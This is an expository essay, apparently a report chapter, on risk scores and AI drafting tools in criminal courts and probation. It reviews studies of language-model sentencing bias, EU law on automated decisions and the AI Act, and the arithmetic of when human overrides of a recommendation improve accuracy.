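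Some of these changes were random, since a model can answer the same question differently twice. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether the changes went mostly in one direction, and found systematic bias in 14 of the 15 models in their main analysis. Where sex affected the result, the models were generally milder to women. They were generally harsher where a rural household registration affected it, as earlier research had found Chinese courts to be.

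The models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and current ones may well come closer. But the models that predicted real sentences more accurately also showed more bias, perhaps because they also copied the courts' faults more closely.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran a much smaller test with up to ten answers per question. The defendant had stolen from patients and was either a doctor or a receptionist. The table shows average sentences in years.

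| Model | Receptionist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 | 3.21 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 | 3.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 | 3.67 |

A fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave no usable answers. Liu treats a longer sentence for the doctor as bias, but a court might reasonably think that a doctor who steals from patients betrays more trust than a receptionist who does. The difference between the models is harder to defend. Gemini gave the receptionist about 22 months more than DeepSeek did for the same crime, a gap nearly as large as the one between the most lenient and most severe federal judges in Boston. A court's choice of product could therefore change everybody's sentence without anyone having decided to change them.

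Models behave more predictably when a clear rule governs the answer. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had, even when instructed to act more like a human judge.

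In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a further experiment, in which judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges ruled inconsistently and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rule without error, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Posner still doubts that models should replace judges, partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. This is also a problem for draft rulings, because an appeal court reviews the written reasons.

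Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against fairness in the particular case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness, and models told to decide justly disregarded the rule. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Liu and Hu's team may have found variation because they asked for a number of months, for which the law gives a wide range and no formula.

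Ignoring sympathy is often right in an appeal on a point of law, but it can be a mistake at sentencing, where judges must usually consider the offender's circumstances. How mildly a model's draft treats a thief who stole milk powder for a starving child might depend on one line of instructions written by a software company. Katz and Zamir found that telling the models to consider sympathy made them only somewhat less rigid. The three models they tested are now more than a year old, so newer ones need the same test.

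### Judges who work with a model

For now, judges are much more likely to consult a model than to delegate a case to it. In a December 2025 survey of US federal judges, 61.6% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only about 22% did so weekly or daily (Practice Source, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*). Only 112 of the 502 judges invited took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The sample included 92 bankruptcy judges, who do not sentence anyone (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

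The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. JudgeGPT is an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani judgments and statutes. The second group got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course.

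Judges trained on the tool sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had access without that training. Districts with more of the trained judges also resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of them resolved about 1,850 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and the rate of appeals did not rise.

The judgments may have improved slightly. A language model compared opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for the judges trained on JudgeGPT and 42% for those without it. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

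Mehmood and colleagues did not measure sentences, and a steady appeal rate is weak evidence that sentences stayed the same. If drafts added a month to every prison term, few defendants would appeal because of it. In about a fifth of their prompts, judges asked the model for something close to a decision, such as the right outcome, the reasoning or a whole order, while giving it little input. Training moved judges towards safer tasks, such as summarising and improving text they had already written.

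Los Angeles could test the effect of drafts on decisions more directly. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the pilot uses motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows live cases. Decided motions can be used to measure how often the software agrees with a judge it could not have influenced. To find out whether it influences judges, the court would have to give them a draft in a random half of new cases, as Dane County did with its bail score.

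The software's design could also reduce the risk of early commitment. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that the interface shapes how judges use model-written text. For example, a program could show the judge the evidence and both sides' arguments first, and hold back its draft until the judge had recorded a provisional view. This would save less time, but it would create the before-and-after record that the Dutch probation service lacked.

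Public opinion is unlikely to force courts to take such precautions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Respondents thought algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed process look legitimate.

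Some legal authorities are more cautious. Ireland's guidelines for judges warn against relying on AI for legal analysis, and courts in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that AI appeared to have largely drafted, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* A defendant who wanted to challenge a sentence on similar grounds would first have to find out that the judge had used an AI draft.

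## European Union law: when advice counts as a decision

Under European Union law, a tool's result can count as a decision even if a person has the final say. In most of the courts discussed so far, the result counts as advice because a person makes the final decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a credit score can itself be a decision if the lender relies on it heavily enough. Lawyers usually call the case *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency that calculated the score.

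### A score that decided a loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

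The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their behaviour.

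The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The score also affected OQ, since the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore met all the conditions of Article 22, even though a bank made the final choice.

The court also worried that splitting the work between two organisations would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank could not provide it because it did not have the formula.

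Such a score is now unlawful unless a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The safeguards must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and challenge the result.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on a factual finding about how banks respond to low scores. If banks had granted loans to a third of the people with low scores, the ruling might have been different. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court looked instead at whether the judge had given independent reasons. A well-written explanation is less likely to satisfy the European test, because that test depends on what usually happens after a low score.

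### The separate law for criminal justice

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, applies when the responsible authorities process data to prevent or prosecute crime or carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may allow such decisions by law if that law provides safeguards, at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin.

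This wording is close to Article 22, so a court could well interpret "decision" the same way. But the CJEU's argument about the gap in protection would be weaker, because the directive's right of access does not expressly include the logic of an automated decision, though its preamble mentions a right to an explanation.

Article 11 would forbid a parole rule like Louisiana's, which nobody has the power to override. A European state could pass a similar statute only if it added a right to human intervention. Kentucky's automatic release of people arrested for minor offences would be easier to defend, because it benefits them.

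The boundary between the two laws is not always clear. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate applied the GDPR to the probation service and found that the service had broken it by not assessing the privacy risks of its four risk tools. If the GDPR governs probation work, the SCHUFA ruling applies directly to the percentage that OxRec produces.

### The test applied to a pre-sentence report

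As with SCHUFA's score, one organisation calculates a probation score and another makes the decision. The software also calculates the percentage automatically, although an officer enters the answers. Whether the score counts as a decision would therefore depend mainly on how strongly the judge draws on it.

Suppose judges imprison 90 of 100 people rated high risk, which looks like "almost all cases". If the crimes were serious and the judges would have imprisoned 85 of them without seeing a score, the score added only about five prison sentences. A bank often knows little about an applicant apart from the score and some figures on income, so its refusals are good evidence of the score's influence. A judge has a whole case file, and much of it supports the same conclusion as the score, so prison sentences are weaker evidence of that influence.

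In the Netherlands, the score also passes through an officer's judgment. Officers' final judgments matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. If judges accepted the officer's view of the risk in a hypothetical 80% of reports, the category would remain unchanged through both steps about 62% of the time. The judge would still have to weigh blame and the seriousness of the crime. A risk score in a pre-sentence report is therefore probably not a decision in the SCHUFA sense in most courts.

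The answer could differ for narrower choices, such as whether someone qualifies for a treatment programme that accepts only low-risk people. The test is also hard to apply to the length of a sentence. A high score might add two months to nearly every prison term without determining whether someone goes to prison, and the ruling does not settle whether that would count as drawing "strongly" on the score.

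### A ban with a human exception

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tools themselves. Article 5(1)(d) forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when objective and verifiable facts already link the person to it.

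Tools that escape the ban may still be "high-risk", a category with strict requirements. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that qualify, and two of its entries matter here:

- Point 6(d) covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, when the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. The Act's definition of law enforcement, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes carrying out criminal penalties, so it can extend to probation.
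- Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Guidance from the European Commission includes software that drafts judgments, so a European court could not treat a product like Learned Hand as ordinary office software.

Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk category, for instance if they perform only a preparatory task, but a system that profiles people cannot. The European Commission applies this rule to tools that estimate the danger to a possible victim of domestic violence. A probation service could not use the exemption for a reoffending score either, even if it regarded the score only as preparation for an officer's judgment.

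The Inspectorate applied these rules to OxRec and found that, at first sight, the tool met the definition of a banned system because it uses profiling to predict crime. However, the officer makes the final assessment of the risk, which does not rest solely on profiling, so the Inspectorate classed OxRec as high-risk. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), likewise note that using it without human involvement would be a prohibited practice.

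The tool's legality therefore depends on how officers use it. If an officer reads the file, forms a view and compares it with the score, the assessment clearly rests on more than profiling. An officer who copies the category, as the service's own training partly encouraged, adds very little. The Inspectorate saw risks to meaningful human intervention but did not conclude that they brought OxRec back under the ban.

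A stricter argument is possible because OxRec's percentage goes into the report automatically, whatever the officer thinks. If a court looked at the percentage separately, as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's score, it might find an assessment based solely on profiling. The best reply is that Annex III implies that some tools for predicting reoffending are lawful. If every score counted as a separate assessment, the ban on such assessments would cover almost all of these tools and leave point 6(d) with little to regulate.

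### Whether OxRec is AI

All this applies only if OxRec is an AI system, which the probation service denied, arguing that OxRec does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that the Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, so adapting is optional. Bijlsma and colleagues agree, and add that most machine-learning systems in use today are also trained once on past cases and do not adapt afterwards.

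The harder issue is inference, the ability to derive from the input how to produce an output. The Act's preamble requires something beyond basic data processing, such as learning or modelling, because a literal reading would include a pocket calculator. The Inspectorate considered that OxRec meets this requirement because its developers derived the weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later reoffending was known. Machine learning from labelled examples works in the same way.

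Bijlsma and colleagues examine two objections. One is that the Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec is not that simple, because it combines many factors and no rule of thumb would give the same result.

They take the other objection more seriously. In classical statistics, people choose the factors and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, say, young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. But this difference does not cleanly separate statistics from machine learning. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning.

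The guidelines favour a broad reading, but they do not bind the courts. Bijlsma and colleagues think a narrower one is defensible and leave the choice to the CJEU. A broad reading could turn the Act into a law on statistics that reaches far into education, banking and medicine. A narrow one might exclude a score that can affect someone's liberty, although the Act lists that use as high-risk.

The broad reading seems to fit the Act's purpose better, at least for tools on the high-risk list, because defendants need a tested and documented tool whether it uses a method from the 1970s or a neural network. But there are limits to how far the Act's purpose can justify widening the definition, and this argument would leave a similar doubt about the same methods in other fields.

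The Inspectorate decided that the three sexual-offence tools are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this because the rules also draw on statistical research, and the exclusion for human-made rules seems to be meant for simpler software, such as a program that filters a customer database. Some risk tools also exist as paper forms. A form filled in by hand is not a "machine-based system", so a probation service could avoid the Act by printing the same questions and weights on paper.

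The data protection rules apply to automated processing whether or not it counts as AI. If OxRec fell outside the AI Act, its use would still have to comply with Article 11 or Article 22.

### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be possible while the system is in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

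OxRec, as the Dutch probation service used it, would have had trouble meeting this standard, because officers could not see how much each answer contributed to the percentage or leave the percentage out of the report.

Being aware of a bias does not necessarily reduce it. In tests, the warnings that Wisconsin requires made no difference to people's bail decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, criticises the Act for concentrating on the companies and agencies that provide a system, when automation bias also comes from the system's design and the setting in which people work. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to enable awareness to be hard to enforce.

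The Dutch case supports the point about setting, because the order of the screens and the training pushed officers towards the score. The service adapted and programmed its version itself, so it might count as both provider and user. Where a court buys a finished product, the seller could provide every required warning, but the court's managers could still give judges ten minutes per case.

In its 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention, which the Inspectorate cites, the Dutch data protection authority warns of both automation bias and anchoring. In earlier advice on Article 22, the authority wrote that officials must know how an automated process works and how it influences the decision, because otherwise they cannot judge whether its result is right in a particular case. By that standard, the probation service's training was inadequate, regardless of the agreement rate.

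The Act does not require a second opinion on a reoffending score. It generally requires two people to confirm a match separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The rule is reasonable for faces, because two people can each compare a face with a photograph. But a second officer who sees the same score before reading the file may repeat the first officer's mistake.

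In October 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation, CM/Rec(2024)5. It calls for transparency, traceability, equality and non-discrimination, according to FAIR-PRESONS's *Socio-technical AI and the Reform of Recidivism Prediction*. The recommendation does not bind governments, but it covers countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, and is aimed at prison and probation services whether or not a tool meets the AI Act's definition.

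### Dates after the 2026 changes

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk rules for new tools in courts and probation | 2 December 2027 |
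| High-risk rules for public authorities' tools that came into use before then | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change in design |

The compliance deadline for older tools depends on when the first copy of a model came into use or onto the market. If a company sells a risk tool to one probation service in November 2027, another service could buy the same unchanged tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

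These dates give public authorities a reason not to update old tools. The Inspectorate wants the probation service to retrain OxRec regularly on newer data. If the service does so before 2 December 2027, it probably keeps the 2030 deadline. If it retrains the tool later and this counts as a significant change in design, the high-risk rules apply immediately, even if the predictions improve. The service would keep the 2030 deadline by leaving the Swedish weights from the 2000s in place.

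The new regulation also weakens the duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and the Inspectorate noted that this duty already applied to the probation service. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Another change could help with the Dutch dispute over the neighbourhood score. The law now allows organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that build them, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. A probation service could use this power to check whether OxRec overestimates the risk of people with a migration background, but the check is optional for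 users of a system.

### A tool designed around the rules

FAIR-PReSONS, an international project with data from Greece, Portugal and Bulgaria, is building a tool, mainly for judges, to assess the risk of reoffending. Its developers want an open-source "co-pilot" that organises evidence, points out blind spots and explains its assessments, but leaves the decision to the judge. The tool would clearly be AI because it is a new machine-learning system, and as a tool for judges it would most naturally fall under the courts' entry in Annex III.

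The system links records of people, court decisions and sentences in a knowledge graph, a network in which each connection has a stated meaning. It combines this graph with neural networks, which find patterns in the data. The graph should help a judge trace which facts lie behind an assessment, but the judge may still be unable to follow how the neural networks weighed them.

To reduce bias, the developers use adversarial debiasing. Usually, this means training a second model to predict a protected characteristic, such as sex, from the first model's predictions, and adjusting the first model until the second can no longer do so. This can make the first model less accurate. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women reoffend. A model whose predictions reveal nothing about sex must give both groups the same average, say 30% if the groups are equal in size. On average, it then overestimates the risk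 for women by ten percentage points and underestimates it for men by the same amount. The project also plans to include gender-sensitive variables, so its developers will have to choose between these aims.

The claim that the framework can separate a propensity for crime from the effects of poverty is also doubtful. Adding education and occupation to the data lets a model measure how strongly they correlate with recorded reoffending, but the correlation does not show whether an unemployed man offended because he was poor or came to police attention because of where he lived.

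For privacy reasons, the team develops and tests the tool on synthetic data for Portugal and anonymised data for Greece and Bulgaria wherever possible. FAIR-PRESONS gives no figures for accuracy or calibration. Synthetic records can show that the software runs correctly, but not how often real people reoffend, so judges would need a test on real outcomes in each country before relying on the tool.

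## What the cases show about how far a recommendation should bind

In its ruling on credit scores, the EU's highest court considered what lenders usually did with a score as well as who had the final say. Tools in courts and probation offices should be assessed the same way, because a recommendation's influence often differs from its legal force. The table groups the tools by the legal force of their recommendations.

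| Formal force | Tool | What it proposes | Who may depart from it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | US federal guidelines, 1987 to 2005 | A range in months | The judge, in unusual cases | Judges' sentences were more alike than after 2005 |
| Binding rule | Louisiana's parole score | No parole without a low rating | Nobody | Paroles fell from 858 to 185 over two years, partly because of the score |
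| Binding rule | Kentucky's automatic release | Release after arrest for a minor offence | No judge takes part | Time in jail fell by 43% |
| Advice with reasons | US federal guidelines since 2005 | A range in months | The judge, subject to appeal | Differences between judges roughly doubled |
| Advice with reasons | Kentucky's bail score | Release without payment | The judge, in a few words | Many more people escaped money bail, but few more left jail |
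| Advice with reasons | Dutch probation score (OxRec) | A risk category | The probation officer | Officers agreed in 78% of cases; effect on sentences unknown |
| Advice with reasons | US federal supervision score (PCRA) | A level of supervision | The officer, with a supervisor's approval | Overrides made predictions worse |
| Advice with reasons | Allegheny County's hotline score | An investigation | The call worker, with a supervisor's approval | Staff investigated more of the highest-risk cases |
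| Advice | Virginia's risk score | An alternative to prison | The judge | No clear change in imprisonment overall |
| Advice | Pennsylvania's risk score | A fuller report | The judge | Judges mostly ignored it |
| Advice | Maryland's guidelines | A range in months | The judge | Arithmetic mistakes changed real sentences |
| Advice | Dane County's bail score | A signature or cash | The judge | Slightly more agreement, no clear change in outcomes |
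| Advice | Chinese sentencing software | A sentence | The judge, though a warning may follow | Faster drafting; effect on sentences unknown |
| Advice | Malaysian sentencing software | A sentence | The magistrate | Judges followed about a third of the recommendations in one sample |
| Advice | Drafting software for judges | A draft ruling or answer | The judge | More cases resolved in Pakistan; effect on sentences unknown |
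| Information only | COMPAS in Wisconsin | Nothing beyond the score | The judge, who must have independent reasons | Loomis's judge said it made no difference |

### Where practice departs from the law

Judges in Maryland did not have to follow the guidelines, but arithmetic mistakes in them still changed people's sentences. In Kentucky, judges needed a reason to reject the recommendation, and the typical judge still usually rejected it.

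One measure of a recommendation's influence is how often it changes a decision that would otherwise have gone against it. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 of every 100 cases when it was not shown. Showing it removed 5.6 of those disagreements, or roughly one in five. Before Kentucky's reform, judges set money bail for about 69 of every 100 people with low and moderate scores. Afterwards they set it for about 15 fewer, again roughly one in five, although Kentucky required judges to give reasons and Dane County did not. The figures come from different studies and different groups of defendants, so the match is partly luck. But a duty to give reasons probably adds little if judges can satisfy it with a few words on the telephone.

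Practical arrangements explain much of the difference between how far a recommendation binds in law and how much it affects sentences. Appeal courts review sentences against the US federal guidelines, and some of China's software warns about unusual sentences. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, judges who followed the advice had to wait for another report.

### Evidence from other courts and from experiments

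Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare research on these tools with drug testing. Checking a score's accuracy is like an early safety trial, comparing it with judges is like a medium-sized trial against the current treatment, and studying judges who have the score is like a large trial that measures patients' health. A tool can pass the early tests and fail the last one, for example because judges disregard it. Studies of judges who have the score therefore matter most for deciding how far a recommendation should bind. Few of them are good, and the reviewers conclude from those few that the effects are modest at most.

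Older research looked more encouraging. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies covering about 1.4 million people. Each study compared people whom staff had assessed with a tool to people whom they had not. With a tool, the odds of detention, imprisonment or a refusal of release were 0.63 times as high, which would reduce 50 people in custody out of 100 to about 39. The odds of reoffending were 0.85 times as high, which would reduce 30 reoffenders in 100 to about 27.

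Neither result remained statistically significant after Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias. States often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to imprison fewer people, so in a weak study the effects of the rest of that effort can be mistaken for effects of the tool. Too few studies examined race for the researchers to draw a conclusion about it. Their search ended in August 2017, so it missed the Dane County trial and the main study of Virginia, both of which found little or no overall benefit.

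Laboratory experiments help explain why the effects are small. In one by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than people who did not, but still clearly less accurately than the algorithm alone. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's advice. People seem to use only part of what a score offers, which is one reason to consider making recommendations binding.

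### Arguments for more force

The argument from accuracy is based on the premise that a sentence should depend partly on whether the person will reoffend. On average, tools predict this at least as well as judges, and overriding a tool usually makes predictions less accurate. A rule against overrides would therefore improve sentencing.

The study of New York bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues supports the premise about judges. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained only to imitate these judges outperformed them, so some of their mistakes must have come from applying their own standards inconsistently.

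But a rule would bind judges to a recommendation, which is a prediction plus a cut-off that somebody chose. In Dane County, the formula called for cash bail so often that following it would have produced more mistakes than the judge made. Another study of the New York data, by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, found that an algorithm improved results when it replaced judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced all their decisions, the result depended on how one weighed jail against crime. The accuracy argument therefore supports binding rules for the kinds of cases in which judges are known to make systematic mistakes, but not for every case with a score.

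The argument from consistency is that people who commit similar crimes in similar circumstances should get similar sentences. They often don't, because judges differ. A binding rule reduces those differences, as the federal guidelines did before 2005. Reitz and Klingele (2019) argue in *Workable Limits on Mass Punishment* that if most sentences fall close to a recommended range, a state can also forecast how many prison beds and treatment places it will need and pay for them in time. Such forecasts could help with the shortage of programmes that Virginia's judges complained about. Reitz and Klingele want guidelines with moderate force, which judges may depart from for reasons that an appeal court can review.

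Consistency depends on which cases count as similar, and the rule's list of facts decides that. Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen had the same score in Louisiana, and only a hearing could show whether anything else distinguished them. Reitz and Klingele doubt that hearings reveal much, because studies have found that behaviour in prison is a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. If they are right, Alexander's clean disciplinary record was weaker evidence than it looked. His near-blindness and his wheelchair were better evidence, but the score apparently included neither. Consistency can also serve any policy, and Reitz and Klingele note that the federal system used its guidelines to increase imprisonment for two decades.

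Supporters of binding recommendations also argue that advice loses its influence over time. A tool is worth paying for only if it changes decisions, and the effects of the scores in Virginia and Kentucky largely disappeared within a few years. But the federal guidelines have been advisory since 2005 and still affect sentences, so advice can keep its influence if judges must explain their departures to a higher court. And judges in Virginia may have stopped using the score because it added little to what they already knew. If so, a binding rule would have kept a weak tool in use after the people with the most experience of it had given it up.

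### Arguments for less force

The main argument against making recommendations binding is that a sentence has purposes that a prediction leaves out. Judges must by law consider blame, which a risk score does not measure. *Punishing Risk* (2018), a legal article, adds that the tools' creators warn that they did not design them for deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long.

This is a strong objection to a binding score but a weaker one to a binding guideline, because a commission can build blame into a recommendation. The federal grid starts with the seriousness of the offence, and under the Model Penal Code even a very high risk score cannot justify a sentence out of proportion to the crime. Making a recommendation advisory does not fully protect the other purposes of a sentence either. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople unknowingly gave more weight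 to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk assessment.

A second objection is that the state owes a person it imprisons a decision by someone who has considered the case and will answer for the result, and a rule that nobody can override takes that away. Defenders of binding rules can reply that the legislature answers for the rules at elections. That reply fits Louisiana poorly, because the statute lets the head of the corrections department choose the instrument.

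Reitz and Klingele would address the problem of responsibility by moving risk scores from parole boards to courtrooms. Prisoners seeking parole have no right to a lawyer, cannot see the worksheet or software, and in many states cannot see their own files. A defendant at sentencing has a lawyer, can dispute the score and can appeal. Loomis had all these protections and still could not find out how COMPAS weighed his answers. They work much better when the formula is public, as Virginia's is.

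A wrong weight in a program affects everybody it scores, whereas a harsh judge affects only the people who come before that judge, and if the program's recommendation is binding, nobody can limit the damage. Correcting one program is easier than correcting hundreds of judges, but someone has to find the error first. In the Netherlands that took about seven years, even though officers were free to depart from the score. Allegheny's call workers coped better with wrong scores because they could see the missing history in a family's file. The freedom to override a score protects people only when whoever can override it has information that can expose the error.

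### How human oversight can excuse a poor tool

Most rules on government algorithms rely on officials' freedom to depart from a recommendation. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues against such rules because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations and training have not reliably solved this. Officials who worry that a tool is inaccurate, unfair or too rigid approve it on condition that a person can override it. This reassures them without fixing the problem, so a tool they might have rejected goes into use. When it fails, the person who made the final decision gets the blame. After Detroit's police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match,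 the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Dutch officials justified OxRec partly by saying that officers made the final judgment. When errors in the tool came to light, the state secretary cited that same human judgment as the reason nobody could establish what harm the errors had done.

Green also finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling. A risk score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, but the Wisconsin court approved Horne's use of COMPAS because it had not changed the sentence. This is a fair criticism of the court's reason for upholding the sentence, but it goes too far if applied to the rule that a score may be one factor among others. A score can change a sentence without being enough to justify it alone, just as a witness can tip a verdict without being enough to prove the case.

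Green's remedy for a tool that omits something essential is to add what is missing or stop using the tool. No score can include everything that matters to a sentence, so this would rule out risk scores at sentencing. Some readers will welcome that, but others may think judges could still use a score as information about reoffending only, as long as they do not treat it as advice on the sentence.

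For tools that remain, Green proposes that an agency publish a justification before adopting one, with evidence that the tool improves decisions and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. American law has hardly any such rules for risk assessment in criminal justice. *Judging Risk* notes that it lacks set criteria for assessments, peer review, and standards for judges who review them. Under Green's proposal, Louisiana's corrections department would have had to defend its choice of TIGER in public. Public review does not guarantee a useful tool, though, since Pennsylvania's commission held hearings for years and judges still found its instrument boring.

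### When overrides improve accuracy

Suppose a tool recommends release or custody in 1,000 cases, and custody is right only for people who would otherwise commit a crime. The tool is right in 700 cases. A judge departs from it in 200.

In a two-way choice, either the judge or the tool must be right whenever they disagree. If the judge is right in 120 of the 200 disagreements, the overrides correct 120 mistakes and introduce 80 new ones, and the number of right decisions rises to 740. If the judge is right in only 80, it falls to 660. More generally, if a person departs from the tool in *d* cases and is right in a share *q* of them, the number of right decisions changes by:

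*dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1)

This is positive only if *q* is more than one half. The human must therefore be right in more than half of the disagreements.

It is hard for a judge to improve on the tool by reversing some of its recommendations. The tool is wrong in 30% of all cases, so a judge who reversed 200 recommendations at random would be right in about 60 of them. To do any good, the judge has to find cases in which the tool is wrong more than half the time. This gets harder as the tool gets better. If it were right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, the judge would have to find cases in which it was wrong more than five times as often as usual.

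However, a judge can improve on the tool's decisions without predicting better than it overall. Suppose the judge disagrees with the tool in 300 cases and is right in 130 of them. Overriding the tool in all 300 would reduce the number of right decisions from 700 to 660. But if the judge overrides it only in the 100 cases that seem clearest, and is right in 60 of those, the number rises to 720. Limiting overrides can therefore matter more than predicting well. Meehl's broken-leg example illustrates the same point for facts that are rare but decisive.

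When a tool has three risk categories, as OxRec does, the person and the tool can disagree and both be wrong. Overrides then improve accuracy if they correct more classifications than they make wrong.

Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Fazel and colleagues point out that inaccurate tools keep some people in custody needlessly and lead to others being released without supervision or treatment and going on to offend. The weight given to each mistake affects the result for the judge who was right in 120 of 200 disagreements. Suppose 140 of these departures were lenient, with the judge releasing someone the tool would have held, and 100 of them were right. The other 60 were severe, and 20 of them were right.

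| How bad the mistakes are | Net gain from lenient departures | Net gain from severe departures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 100 − 40 = +60 | 20 − 40 = −20 | +40 |
| A crime after release is three times as bad | 100 − 120 = −20 | 60 − 40 = +20 | 0 |
| Needless custody is three times as bad | 300 − 40 = +260 | 20 − 120 = −100 | +160 |

If a crime after release is *k* times as bad as needless custody, a lenient departure from the recommendation is worth making only if its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), and a severe departure only if its chance is above 1/(1 + *k*). When *k* is three, the thresholds are 75% and 25%. If needless custody is instead three times as bad as a crime after release, the thresholds swap.

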